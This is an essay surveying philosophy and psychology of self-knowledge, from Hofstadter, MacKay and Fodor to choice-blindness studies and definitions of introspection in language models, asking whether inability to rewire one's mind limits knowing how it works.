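# Whether a mind that cannot deliberately rewire itself can know how it works, in people and in artificial systems

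## The question, and what it means to know or change one's own mind

Philosophers mostly use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, thinks, believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, though they disagree about how. Self-knowledge may or may not include knowledge of the machinery that produces the thoughts. People also cannot alter that machinery by deciding to, and one might infer that a mind that cannot rewire itself at will therefore cannot know how it works. Computer programs that describe themselves raise the question in a new form, because engineers can copy, read and edit the programs' machinery.

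Learning to ride a bicycle shows both limits in one person. Suppose a woman who has never ridden reads up on the physics. She learns from Wertheim's letter *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding* (2007) that when the bicycle leans, she should steer towards the lean, because the resulting curve counters the fall. The letter also gives the radius of the curve that balances gravity at speed v and lean A as R = v²/(g sin A), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (an approximation, good for small leans). For a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 19 metres at 4 metres per second and less than 5 metres at half that speed, which is why a slow bicycle is harder to keep upright.

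Someone learning to ride a bicycle can know how to turn the handlebars and still fall off because her hands do not move in time. She cannot create the missing connections in her brain by deciding to have them. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, imagines a person who receives a detailed description of their own connectome, the map of the brain's wiring. Even that person could not directly modify a particular synapse, the junction through which one neuron passes signals to another and whose strength changes with learning.

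She practises until she can ride, but she cannot say what changed. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that cyclists may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong one, and still cycle happily. The usual wrong idea, according to the University of Cambridge, is that the gyroscopic effect of the spinning wheels keeps the bicycle up. At a leisurely pace the wheels are too light and too slow for that, and if the effect were enough, any novice could ride without learning to balance. The steering rule is incomplete too. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* reports that a bicycle pushed and released without a rider stays up for about 20 seconds. The new cyclist therefore lacks a full account of what the bicycle does, as well as of what her brain does.

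### The argument from missing control

The case suggests an argument:

1. A mind cannot change its own circuits just by intending to change them.
2. Whatever a mind cannot change in that way, it cannot fully know from the inside.
3. So a mind cannot fully know its own workings from the inside.

Step 1 is close to a plain fact about people, once "just by intending" is clearly defined. The dispute is over step 2, which infers a lack of knowledge from a lack of control. The bicycle example does not establish this step, because both could have a common cause without either producing the other. Perhaps the circuits that balance a bicycle have few connections to the parts of the brain that make decisions or to the parts that produce speech.

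Itches are also an obvious difficulty for step 2, because a person cannot switch off an itch by intending to, yet knows about it as well as anyone knows anything. Agentialists, who trace self-knowledge to agency, come closest to supporting the step. They hold that believing and intending are things a person does, so the person knows them partly as their author and not only as a spectator. But agentialists of this sort treat itches and tickles as states that people merely undergo, and they allow that people know sensations by observation. That makes control one source of self-knowledge, while step 2 makes the much bigger claim that it is the only source, or at least the only source of full knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that agentialists owe an explanation of how control over a fact yields knowledge of it. In most cases of knowledge the belief depends on the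 fact, as an owner's belief about where the dog is has to vary with where the dog is, and control is a different relation.

A good deal turns, too, on what "workings" means. In a well-known study from the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people in a shopping centre why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The pairs were all alike, and position had influenced the choice. The shoppers seemed unaware of this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. Three different things are there for a shopper to know:

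- **Content:** what she believes or wants, for instance that this pair is the best.
- **Process:** how she came to believe it, including the influence of position.
- **Implementation:** the neurons and synapses that carried the process out.

A limit on one of these kinds of knowledge need not limit the others. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to the process, but granted them near certainty about their attitudes and current sensations. The people in the shop knew nothing about the implementation, and nobody had expected them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no major contemporary philosopher thinks introspection can discover everything mental. Early visual processing and the detection of phonemes, the sound units of speech, are standard exceptions. The three-step argument is most plausible for implementation. Using it to cast doubt on people's knowledge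 of their own beliefs requires a further argument.

### Changing a mind at will

Philosophers who ask whether people can choose their beliefs have worked out most of the vocabulary for describing control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic voluntarism* (2008) defines direct voluntary control as control over acts that happen as soon as a person chooses them, such as thinking of a favourite song. Control is indirect when the person has to do something else to bring the result about. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody can speak a foreign language just by choosing to, but people can choose to take lessons and practise, so they have indirect control over whether they learn one.

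An inducement can get you to raise your arm at once. In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett asks whether one could also get you to believe something at once, if the person offering it supplies no evidence and does not merely get you to do something else that leads to the belief. No reward could get the woman to strengthen one of her synapses at once, though a large reward might get her to take cycling lessons, which would alter her synapses.

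She lacks what this report calls deliberate reconfiguration: changing a state or mechanism of one's own mind just by intending the change, without practice, drugs, training or tools. People do have some direct control over the content of their minds, and through it they affect the implementation. Someone who decides to think of a song changes the activity of many neurons, just as someone who raises an arm makes motor neurons fire. But they choose only the song or the arm movement, and can neither aim nor describe the neural changes involved.

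Report and control can also each occur without the other. The itch is a case of report without control. Polanyi cites a case of control without report, a 1959 experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times. These cases show that the two abilities do not always go together, but they leave room for a weaker connection, for example that control improves knowledge where a person has both.

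### Knowing a mind from the inside

Introspection here means forming a judgment about one's own current mental states or processes by a route that depends on those states themselves. A man who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has learned something about his mind, but few philosophers would call it introspection. The states must also be current. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps "introspection" for a system's access to its internal states, and proposes "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for its ability to predict how it would respond in an imagined situation.

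Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same visible evidence does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without watching how you behave around food. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) offer a "lightweight" conception of introspection that does not require privileged access. On this view, a system introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, wakes him, shows him the reading and asks whether he has a fever. His correct answer would count as introspection on the lightweight view, although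 anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well. Their own definition for artificial systems requires a process that need not be perfectly reliable but must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In a footnote, Song and colleagues consider amending their definition of introspection to exclude "low level" states, because a model with an efficient shortcut to the value of one of its own neurons would not, intuitively, be introspecting. That may suit their purposes, but it would be a mistake here, because nobody could then count as introspecting their own circuitry by definition, whatever the reason turned out to be.

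*What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) defines introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information usable for "online behavioural control", meaning the regulation of current behaviour. For example, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room. On this definition, a scientist who works out their own mental state from brain scans is not introspecting, because with present technology the result would not usually arrive in a form that could guide what they do next.

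The definition concerns control over behaviour, so it does not support step 2. The person who leaves the room has not removed the temptation, and the definition does not require that they could. Kammerer and Frankish also describe an imaginary creature, the neuralist, whose introspection presents its states in neural terms, such as dopamine levels and the spiking frequencies of particular pathways. They do not say that the neuralist can change those frequencies by intending to. If such a creature is possible, knowing how one's mind is implemented does not logically require being able to reconfigure it deliberately, and step 2 has to rest on facts about particular kinds of mind.

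The word "fully" in the argument is also suspect. Philosophers call a person infallible about a mental state if they cannot be mistaken in thinking they are in it, and omniscient about it if being in the state is enough for knowing that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist's mistaken claim that she distrusts her mother. Kate actually trusts her mother, so she is wrong about the distrust and unaware of the trust. Few philosophers today, if any, claim infallibility or omniscience about all mental states. Complete knowledge of one's own workings would require still more, since it would have to include every process and every synapse. The conclusion in step 3 could therefore be true but not very informative. The person who left the room was able to act on knowing one fact about one state.

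### Weights, activations and the edge of the system

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very long calculation. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine how it calculates, and they correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. In each run, the program turns a piece of text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines the results and passes them on. The numbers produced along the way, called activations, are temporary and depend on the input, a little like the firing of neurons. The network then scores every possible next word or word fragment, and the program adds one of them to the text and starts the next run with the same weights.

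Training is the earlier stage that sets the weights. A procedure called an optimizer measures how bad the network's outputs are on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The basic rule is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The optimizer repeats this a great many times. As Koch notes, an ordinary language model's weights generally stay fixed once the model is in use. If it picks up a new task from examples in the user's message, the change is in its activations and its input text.

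*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Its example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of the activations' overall size passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and it would use information that the input alone does not supply. Still, it is more like a smoke alarm than a judgment about oneself, and a test based only on the printed words could not distinguish the two.

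Whether a trained model modified itself depends on the system boundary, meaning what counts as the system. Self-modification here is a lasting change in how a system works, caused by the system's own operation. If the system is the model alone, the optimizer changed it from outside. If the system includes the optimizer, it changed itself, though blindly, because no part of it has to represent what is happening. Koch argues that the wider boundary changes which system the claim is about and gives the original model no new power.

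Whether a person has modified themselves also depends on where we draw the boundary. A whole brain contains its own learning mechanisms, so a brain that learns to cycle has modified itself. If we draw the boundary around only the part that deliberates and talks, the new synapses look like something the rest of the brain did to it, much as the optimizer changed the model. Comparisons between people and machines go wrong when they draw the boundary differently for each, for instance by comparing a cyclist's unaided report with what engineers can learn about a network using instruments. A model given a file of its own weights is in the same position as the person with the connectome. It has a description that anyone else with the file could also read, and it cannot act on what it reads unless it has tools for editing the weights it runs on.

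## Early arguments that thought cannot reach its own machinery, 1950 to 1983

Douglas Hofstadter raised the problem of the system boundary in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). His example was a program in LISP, a language that stores programs as lists, in the same form as their data. A LISP program can therefore find and rewrite its own instructions while it runs. But a second program, the interpreter, has to read and carry out those instructions. Hofstadter points out, in passages quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, that at this lower level only the interpreter is running, and the supposed self-modification is just a change in the interpreter's data.

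He thought people were in much the same position. They do change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, but he called all of these "software rules". The neurons underneath keep working in the same simple way, and nobody can make them work in a non-neural way by thinking. People feel self-programmed because they notice thoughts altering other thoughts but don't notice the neurons. He compared this to Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands seem to draw each other and the viewer forgets that Escher drew both.

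The argument shows that thought cannot change the laws governing neurons. But a mechanic can tune an engine without changing the laws of combustion, and for a mind that wants to rewire itself, the connections between neurons matter more than the laws. Those connections do change. *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do* describes brains as largely engaged in processes that change themselves, since making a memory alters what the brain may do later. The LISP comparison makes this easy to overlook, because the program's rewriting does not change the interpreter, whereas learning changes the tissue that does the brain's computing. An artificial neural network is a closer match to the brain, because training alters its weights but not the rule for using them.

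Being fixed does not make something hard to know either. People have measured the boiling point of water, though nobody can change it by deciding to. A LISP program could even read its interpreter's code if a programmer gave it the file. Hofstadter did believe that introspection stops short of the neurons. In a sentence that the science writer Horgan also quotes, he places them in nooks and crannies "too remote for us to reach with our high-level introspective probes". *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a Scientific American review of a later book of his, describes a self that "need know nothing of neurons". But this claim is separate from the one about fixed rules, and he explains it differently. He imagined a robot that contains a model of itself and lets the model influence its decisions. The model cannot keep track of everything that goes on inside the robot, so the robot cannot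 identify where its decisions come from. The power to rewire itself would not help unless it could also monitor more.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter did not argue that Gödel's theorem prevents minds from understanding themselves. The theorem shows that formal systems of a certain strength cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. He thought we could reasonably hope to understand brains in general, as we understand car engines in general, but that understanding one particular brain in every detail, especially one's own, was a very different task. The woman on the bicycle could learn the general principles from a neuroscience course and would then know a good deal about how her brain works, but only in the way she knows how other people's brains work.

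Hofstadter also refused to treat machines as a special case, arguing that people have desires even though they did not program themselves from nothing. He was answering Arthur Samuel, an early AI researcher. In Hofstadter's version of Samuel's argument, which he admitted was a caricature, no computer wants anything because somebody else programmed it, and only a machine that had programmed itself from nothing could have desires of its own.

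### Telling people what they are about to do

Karl Popper proposed a logical limit on self-prediction in two papers of 1950. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper considered a predictor that knows every physical law and can do any calculation, but is part of the physical world it has to predict. Once another system obtains information about the predictor, that system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The two now form one system, so the predictor has to predict itself. Popper argued that it cannot, partly for physical reasons and partly for a logical reason based on Gödel's theorem. He concluded that the universe as a whole is not deterministic, and would not be even without quantum mechanics.

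Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, credited Popper with the basic logical point but applied it to people making decisions, and he did not conclude that the brain is indeterministic. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A scientist can see everything in your brain and calculate what will happen next. He writes down a description and offers it to you to believe.
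2. If the description covers the part of your brain concerned with metabolism, you can believe it and nothing changes.
3. If it covers the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast you breathe. The scientist can allow for this, and can arrive at a description that will be right once you have read it.
4. If it covers the part of your brain that is waiting to take the description in, believing it puts that part into a new state. The scientist cannot allow for this, because your brain would already have to be in the state that the description is supposed to produce.
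5. So you would be wrong to believe the description, even if it was accurate while he kept it to himself. MacKay holds that the truth is something anyone would be right to believe, so he declines to call the description true and says that it is "logically indeterminate" for you.
6. What you would be right to believe is that you have a decision to make, and that nothing will settle it unless you make it.

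Most of the difficulty is in the contrast between steps 3 and 4. Suppose that a person who reads that she is taking r breaths a minute then takes 12 + r/4. If the scientist writes 12, she will take 15 and the note will be wrong, but if he writes 16, she will take 16. In general, he needs a description d for which d = f(d), where f(d) is the state that results from believing d. MacKay accepts that such a description exists for breathing but denies that one exists for the part of the brain that receives the description.

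He is probably right about a description that covers every neuron one by one. If a brain needs more than one neuron to record the state of one neuron, it cannot hold a record of them all. Most predictions that people care about are much coarser than this. MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, takes someone who is about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who wanted to announce the choice would have to allow for the effect of his announcement, then for the effect of allowing for it, and so on without end. But the same regress arises with breathing, where it settles on 16. Whether it settles at breakfast depends on how the person reacts to what she hears:

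| Kind of chooser | Hears "porridge" | Hears "prunes" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has porridge | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Always has prunes | Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Goes along with predictions | Porridge | Prunes | Both |
| Defies predictions | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Every announced prediction of a person's choice will be false only if that person defies predictions. MacKay says anyone can check from experience that hearing a prediction of their choice just gives them another chance to make up their mind. He is right, but someone who hates prunes will use that chance to pick porridge again, and an observer who knew her brain completely would know that she will. MacKay meant his argument to cover all voluntary action, but it seems to cover rather less.

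Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, proved a stronger result, but only for people who want to defy the predictor. His condition is u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ, where u is the value to the chooser of picking something the predictor did not expect, and ūᵢ is the value of option i if he did expect it. This means that surprising him matters more to her than which option she gets. She also knows all the information he is using and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that she would choose porridge, she would work this out and choose prunes instead, so the prediction would be false. The predictor therefore cannot correctly infer her choice from that information, even if he keeps his prediction to himself, because she can reproduce his reasoning.

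Scriven's result has limits, several of which he acknowledged. A predictor may succeed if he has information that the chooser does not know he has. If she is choosing between two dishes, she can defeat only one predictor at a time, because a second who names the other dish will be right. Scriven also allowed that people could find out afterwards what had caused her choice. This matters because someone who can explain every choice afterwards may understand very well how the chooser works.

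A secret prediction could also succeed in MacKay's version if the brain is deterministic. After his lecture, Major C. W. Hume asked about a physiologist who calculates that telling a man he will choose porridge will make him choose prunes "out of cussedness". The physiologist could privately predict prunes and tell the man porridge. MacKay replied that the physiologist could not then claim that the man ought to believe him. A person predicting her own choice, however, cannot keep the forecast from herself. If she tends to defy forecasts, she will not have a stable one until she has decided.

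Hume also asked whether one could set up the same situation in a computer program. MacKay said that one could reproduce its logic, but that a computer handles only tokens of beliefs, so nothing is true or false for the computer. The prediction problem does not seem to need beliefs, though. Takács describes a device with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A computer with complete information about the device, including its wiring diagram, has to press a button at 11:59 to record its prediction. A simple circuit detects which button it has pressed and lights the other bulb. The prediction will be wrong, so this sort of unpredictability is compatible with full knowledge of how a system works. Takács takes Popper's side on determinism, but the circuit is deterministic, and a bystander who sees the computer press a button knows which bulb will light.

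MacKay's reasoning also runs counter to step 2 of the argument from missing control, which ties ignorance to a lack of control. In his account, a scientist can safely describe to you the processes that your beliefs do not affect, such as an advanced sneeze, an eye-blink or a knee-jerk, which you can do nothing to help or hinder. The problem arises with the parts of the brain that respond to what you learn. If he is right, people sometimes lack advance knowledge of their own minds because they have too much influence over them.

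### Looking at a mind while it works

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that even looking at one's own mind disturbs it. In *Self-Examination*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks what it takes to say truthfully whether you have just smiled. In his theory, a mind consists of many small processes called agents. To answer the question, the agents responsible for speech have to use records of what certain other agents did a moment ago. A person can report the smile but knows hardly anything about the other activities that go into speaking and acting.

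He gives several reasons for this. Signals take time to pass between the parts of a mind, so its "present state" is not a sound idea. Each attempt to reflect on a mental state changes it, so the result is like a blurred photograph of something moving too fast. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* he attributes the problem to temporary memories, which a person distorts by examining them. The systems that control memory also seem to have too little temporary storage to represent their own activities in much detail. And people are mostly busy making and carrying out plans, so they have little practical need to describe their mental states. Some of these ideas predate the book, whose description of consciousness he adapted from his epilogue to a 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*.

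The delays seem the least damaging of these problems. A person who reports a thought is describing one from a moment ago, but the report can still be accurate. Disturbance is more serious, but how serious depends on its size, and Minsky gives no measurements. Someone who knew how reflection usually affects thought could allow for it, as MacKay's scientist does with breathing.

The shortage of memory is harder to overcome, since care cannot make a complete record fit into a store that is too small for it. But the shortage only prevents a mind from having a complete description all at once. A person can attend to one thing and then another. In *Reflective Thinking*, from a later book, Minsky concludes that anything like a human mind will need several incomplete models of itself, each representing certain aspects of what the whole system does.

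None of these reasons depends on a mind being unable to change its own machinery. A mind that could rewire itself at will would still have delays between its parts and would still disturb what it examined. If it gave itself more memory, it would also have more memory to describe.

### What beliefs cannot alter

Hofstadter, MacKay and Minsky relied mainly on reasoning and thought experiments. Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and Cognition*, proposed an experimental test for which processes in a mind are fixed. He called a mind's basic operations its functional architecture, by analogy with the operations built into a computer. In the test, an experimenter changes what a person believes or wants. If a process changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal, it is not part of the architecture. A process that never changes in this way is "cognitively impenetrable". Fatigue,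 drugs or injury may still alter it, but not in ways that follow from what the person believes.

Pylyshyn used the test in a dispute about mental images. In experiments in the 1970s, people memorised a map of an island, pictured it, and moved their attention from one place on it to another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and some psychologists inferred that images have something like spatial distance built into them. Pylyshyn suspected that people were reproducing what they knew about looking across a real map. When people had to judge the compass direction between two places, without being asked to imagine travelling between them, distance no longer affected how long they took. So the delay probably came from how people understood the task, not from the architecture.

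A person cannot deliberately reconfigure an impenetrable process, at least not immediately. But whether a person's beliefs can alter a process is a separate question from whether the person knows about it. If Pylyshyn was right about the maps, people's knowledge of real scanning affected how long they took, perhaps without their realising it.

Jerry Fodor applied a related idea to perception in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems that work quickly and automatically. Modules are "informationally encapsulated", meaning they cannot use most of what the person knows. He also held that the central systems, where people form beliefs and make decisions, receive a module's final output but have only limited access to its intermediate steps.

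The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of encapsulation. Two lines have the same length, but one has fins that fold back over it, like ordinary arrowheads, and the other has fins that open outwards. The line with the outward-opening fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and firmly believes they are equal. On Fodor's account, her central systems have the measurement, but her visual module cannot use it.

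She knows how the lines look to her, although she cannot change it by wanting to. But she cannot tell from looking how her visual system arrived at the two apparent lengths. The ruler test does not establish this second limit, because it concerns only whether her beliefs can affect the module, not whether she can access information about the module's steps. Fodor needed other examples for that. One was a party trick in which somebody looks at their watch, tells the time, and then cannot say what shape the numerals are, although their visual system had presumably processed those shapes to read the watch.

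Fodor expected encapsulation and limited access to go together, but he listed them as separate properties, and one is easy to imagine without the other. A module might be unaffected by a person's beliefs and still send a full record of its steps to the systems that produce speech. The person could then explain exactly why one line looked longer than another, but it would still look longer. If real modules lack both kinds of connection, the two limits would have a common cause, as the cyclist's limits may.

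Charles Judd reported in 1902 that the illusion shrank with practice, as people compared the lines over many trials. This is consistent with the claim that a new belief leaves the illusion intact, but it suggests that people have some indirect control over how they see the lines.

Pylyshyn and Fodor had thus turned a philosophical claim about what thought can reach into one that experiments could test. An experimenter can keep the lines the same, give people a new belief or a reward for seeing them differently, and measure whether the illusion changes. To test self-knowledge separately, the experimenter could ask the same people how they judged the lengths and compare their answers with what actually affects their judgments.

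## Whether control over a state is what gives knowledge of it, from 1973 on

Six years before Fodor's book, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared people's explanations of their judgments with what had really influenced them. In their stockings study, 52 shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but denied that position had affected them.

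Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers may have been too embarrassed to admit to something so silly. Embarrassment is a less likely explanation for the results of another of their studies, in which 81 students memorised word pairs. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers asked them to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports bore little relation to the pairs' actual effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others many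 more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and people had to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. If someone was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and the person usually found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

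Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain themselves in this way are judging which causes would be plausible, as they would for anybody else, rather than looking back at what went on in their minds. If that is right, someone who never took part should give much the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each detail had affected each judgment, while outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

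On intelligence, the readers' answers correlated at 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On the other three judgments, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. The readers did not meet this standard, which is in effect a test for privileged access.

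But the test compared group averages, so it could have missed a lot of self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less. Their reactions would average out to zero, and so would their reports, even if every reader described her own reaction perfectly. An outsider who guessed that the coffee made no difference would then look as well informed as the readers.

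### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap straight away in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including every later claim to have noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

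People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking a woman's dark hair after picking a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so the original reasons had not always disappeared.

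Faces are hard to put into words, but the effect also occurs with other choices. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reported that people who tasted jam or smelled tea detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers have since found choice blindness in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

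These people had ordinary control over their choices, since the experimenters swapped the photographs only afterwards. Making a choice therefore does not guarantee that a person will remember which option they chose, let alone why. The experiment also shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice without drawing on what led to it. It does not show that they do this when nobody has swapped the photographs, though Johansson and colleagues raised that possibility.

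### When people are right about themselves

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects went wrong because of what the researchers asked them. In their theory, people can put into words what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and have to infer an answer. A shopper can see where the stockings are, but she has no reason to attend to how their position affects her opinion of them.

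The theory also suggests that people will give better reports if they think aloud while they work, which records what they attend to. Asking them after dozens of trials how they generally did the task is riskier, because by then they will have forgotten most of the details, and practice may have made the steps automatic. Ericsson and Simon also explained how to judge an answer. A woman who says that she solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but if she can name the stages, and they fit the other evidence about how she solved it, her answer is hard to explain unless she remembers them.

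In 2002, Wilson conceded that people do have privileged access to the causes of a response to the extent that the "conscious self" produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage.

Attention complicates the question about control, because people can direct their attention to a state that they cannot change. Someone with an itch can concentrate on where it is and how strong it is without being able to stop it. If attention improves self-knowledge, then control over where to look helps, even without control over the state itself. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the choice-blindness experiment and had an expert guide people through describing some of their choices. With this help, people noticed 80% of the times that the photograph they had chosen was swapped for another. They may have gained access to how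 they had decided, as the researchers believe, or they may just have remembered the photograph better after talking about it at length.

The best evidence that people can know how they make a decision comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had influenced their choices, and the researchers compared these ratings with the importance calculated from the choices. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. In a third, where people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one of their choices, it averaged 0.57.

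About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without those people, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

The researchers then showed other people the same choices and paid them for accurately working out what had mattered to the person who made them. These observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices. Nisbett and Bellows had not found this advantage over outsiders, which appeared once researchers measured individuals. The advantage need not come from introspection. People might remember earlier choices or have theories about their own tastes, although those with more experience of choosing homes or films were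 no more accurate. The task also set out every feature in a table, where it was easy to attend to, and features are seldom presented that way in everyday life.

People are less accurate about influences they are not trying to use. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. People's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with the real influence at 0.3 to 0.45. The reports were clearly better than guesses, but accounted for only about a tenth to a fifth of the variation.

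In these experiments, control and knowledge tend to go together. A person choosing a home can decide to ignore the traffic, and she can also say how much it mattered to her. The position of the stockings affected shoppers without their intending or knowing it. Authorship, experiment and a common cause are at least three possible explanations for this pattern. Grouping them this way is a reconstruction, since philosophers and psychologists developed the ideas separately and mostly for other purposes.

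### Authorship: knowing a belief by making up one's mind

In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Suppose a woman knew she could make herself believe it was raining, whether or not it was. She could hardly regard the result as her belief about the weather, because she would know that it did not depend on the weather.

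Williams's argument, though not about self-knowledge, is a problem for step 2 of the argument from missing control, which says that a mind cannot fully know from the inside anything it cannot change just by intending to. If Williams is right, step 2 implies that people cannot fully know their own beliefs from the inside, yet they seem to know most of them very easily.

Philosophers who connect self-knowledge to agency therefore need another kind of control. Pamela Hieronymi argues that people control their beliefs by answering questions. When a woman looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining, she has formed the belief, and she will revise it if she finds that the water is coming from somebody watering plants upstairs. She cannot change the belief for a reward, the way she could move a chair. It is still up to her, because it depends on what she takes to be good reasons.

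Richard Moran based an account of self-knowledge on this sort of control in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He started from an observation by Gareth Evans. If somebody asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. Moran held that you can answer this way because reaching a conclusion settles what you believe.

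Some attitudes do not respond to a person's reasons. Suppose Kate's therapist had been right and she really did distrust her mother. His evidence convinces her that she does, but when she asks herself whether her mother is trustworthy, she can think only of reasons to trust her. She knows about her distrust only as she might know about a stranger's. Moran describes a similar patient, who accepts her analyst's account of her feelings but cannot express them as her own view.

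Kate still knows about the distrust but has lost one way of knowing it, so authorship supports a weaker claim than step 2. Authorship also involves control by reasons, whereas step 1 is about control by intention. People can't change a belief by intending to, any more than they can change a synapse, yet authorship is supposed to explain why they know their beliefs so well. If the argument uses control by intention in step 1 and control by reasons in step 2, its conclusion does not follow.

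Authorship also gives a person little knowledge of how an attitude came about. When a person in Johansson's experiment explained why she preferred the face in the photo she was holding, she may have looked at it and formed an opinion on the spot. If so, she was probably right about what she now thought but wrong about what had happened a minute earlier. A shopper who praises the knit of her stockings may likewise be giving what she considers good reasons for the choice, when the interviewer wants to know what caused it.

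### Experiment: finding out what causes what

People often find it difficult to see that one thing caused another, even when they can see both. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. The students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most also found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were essentially the same in both versions. His coldness had put them off his accent, but they said the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

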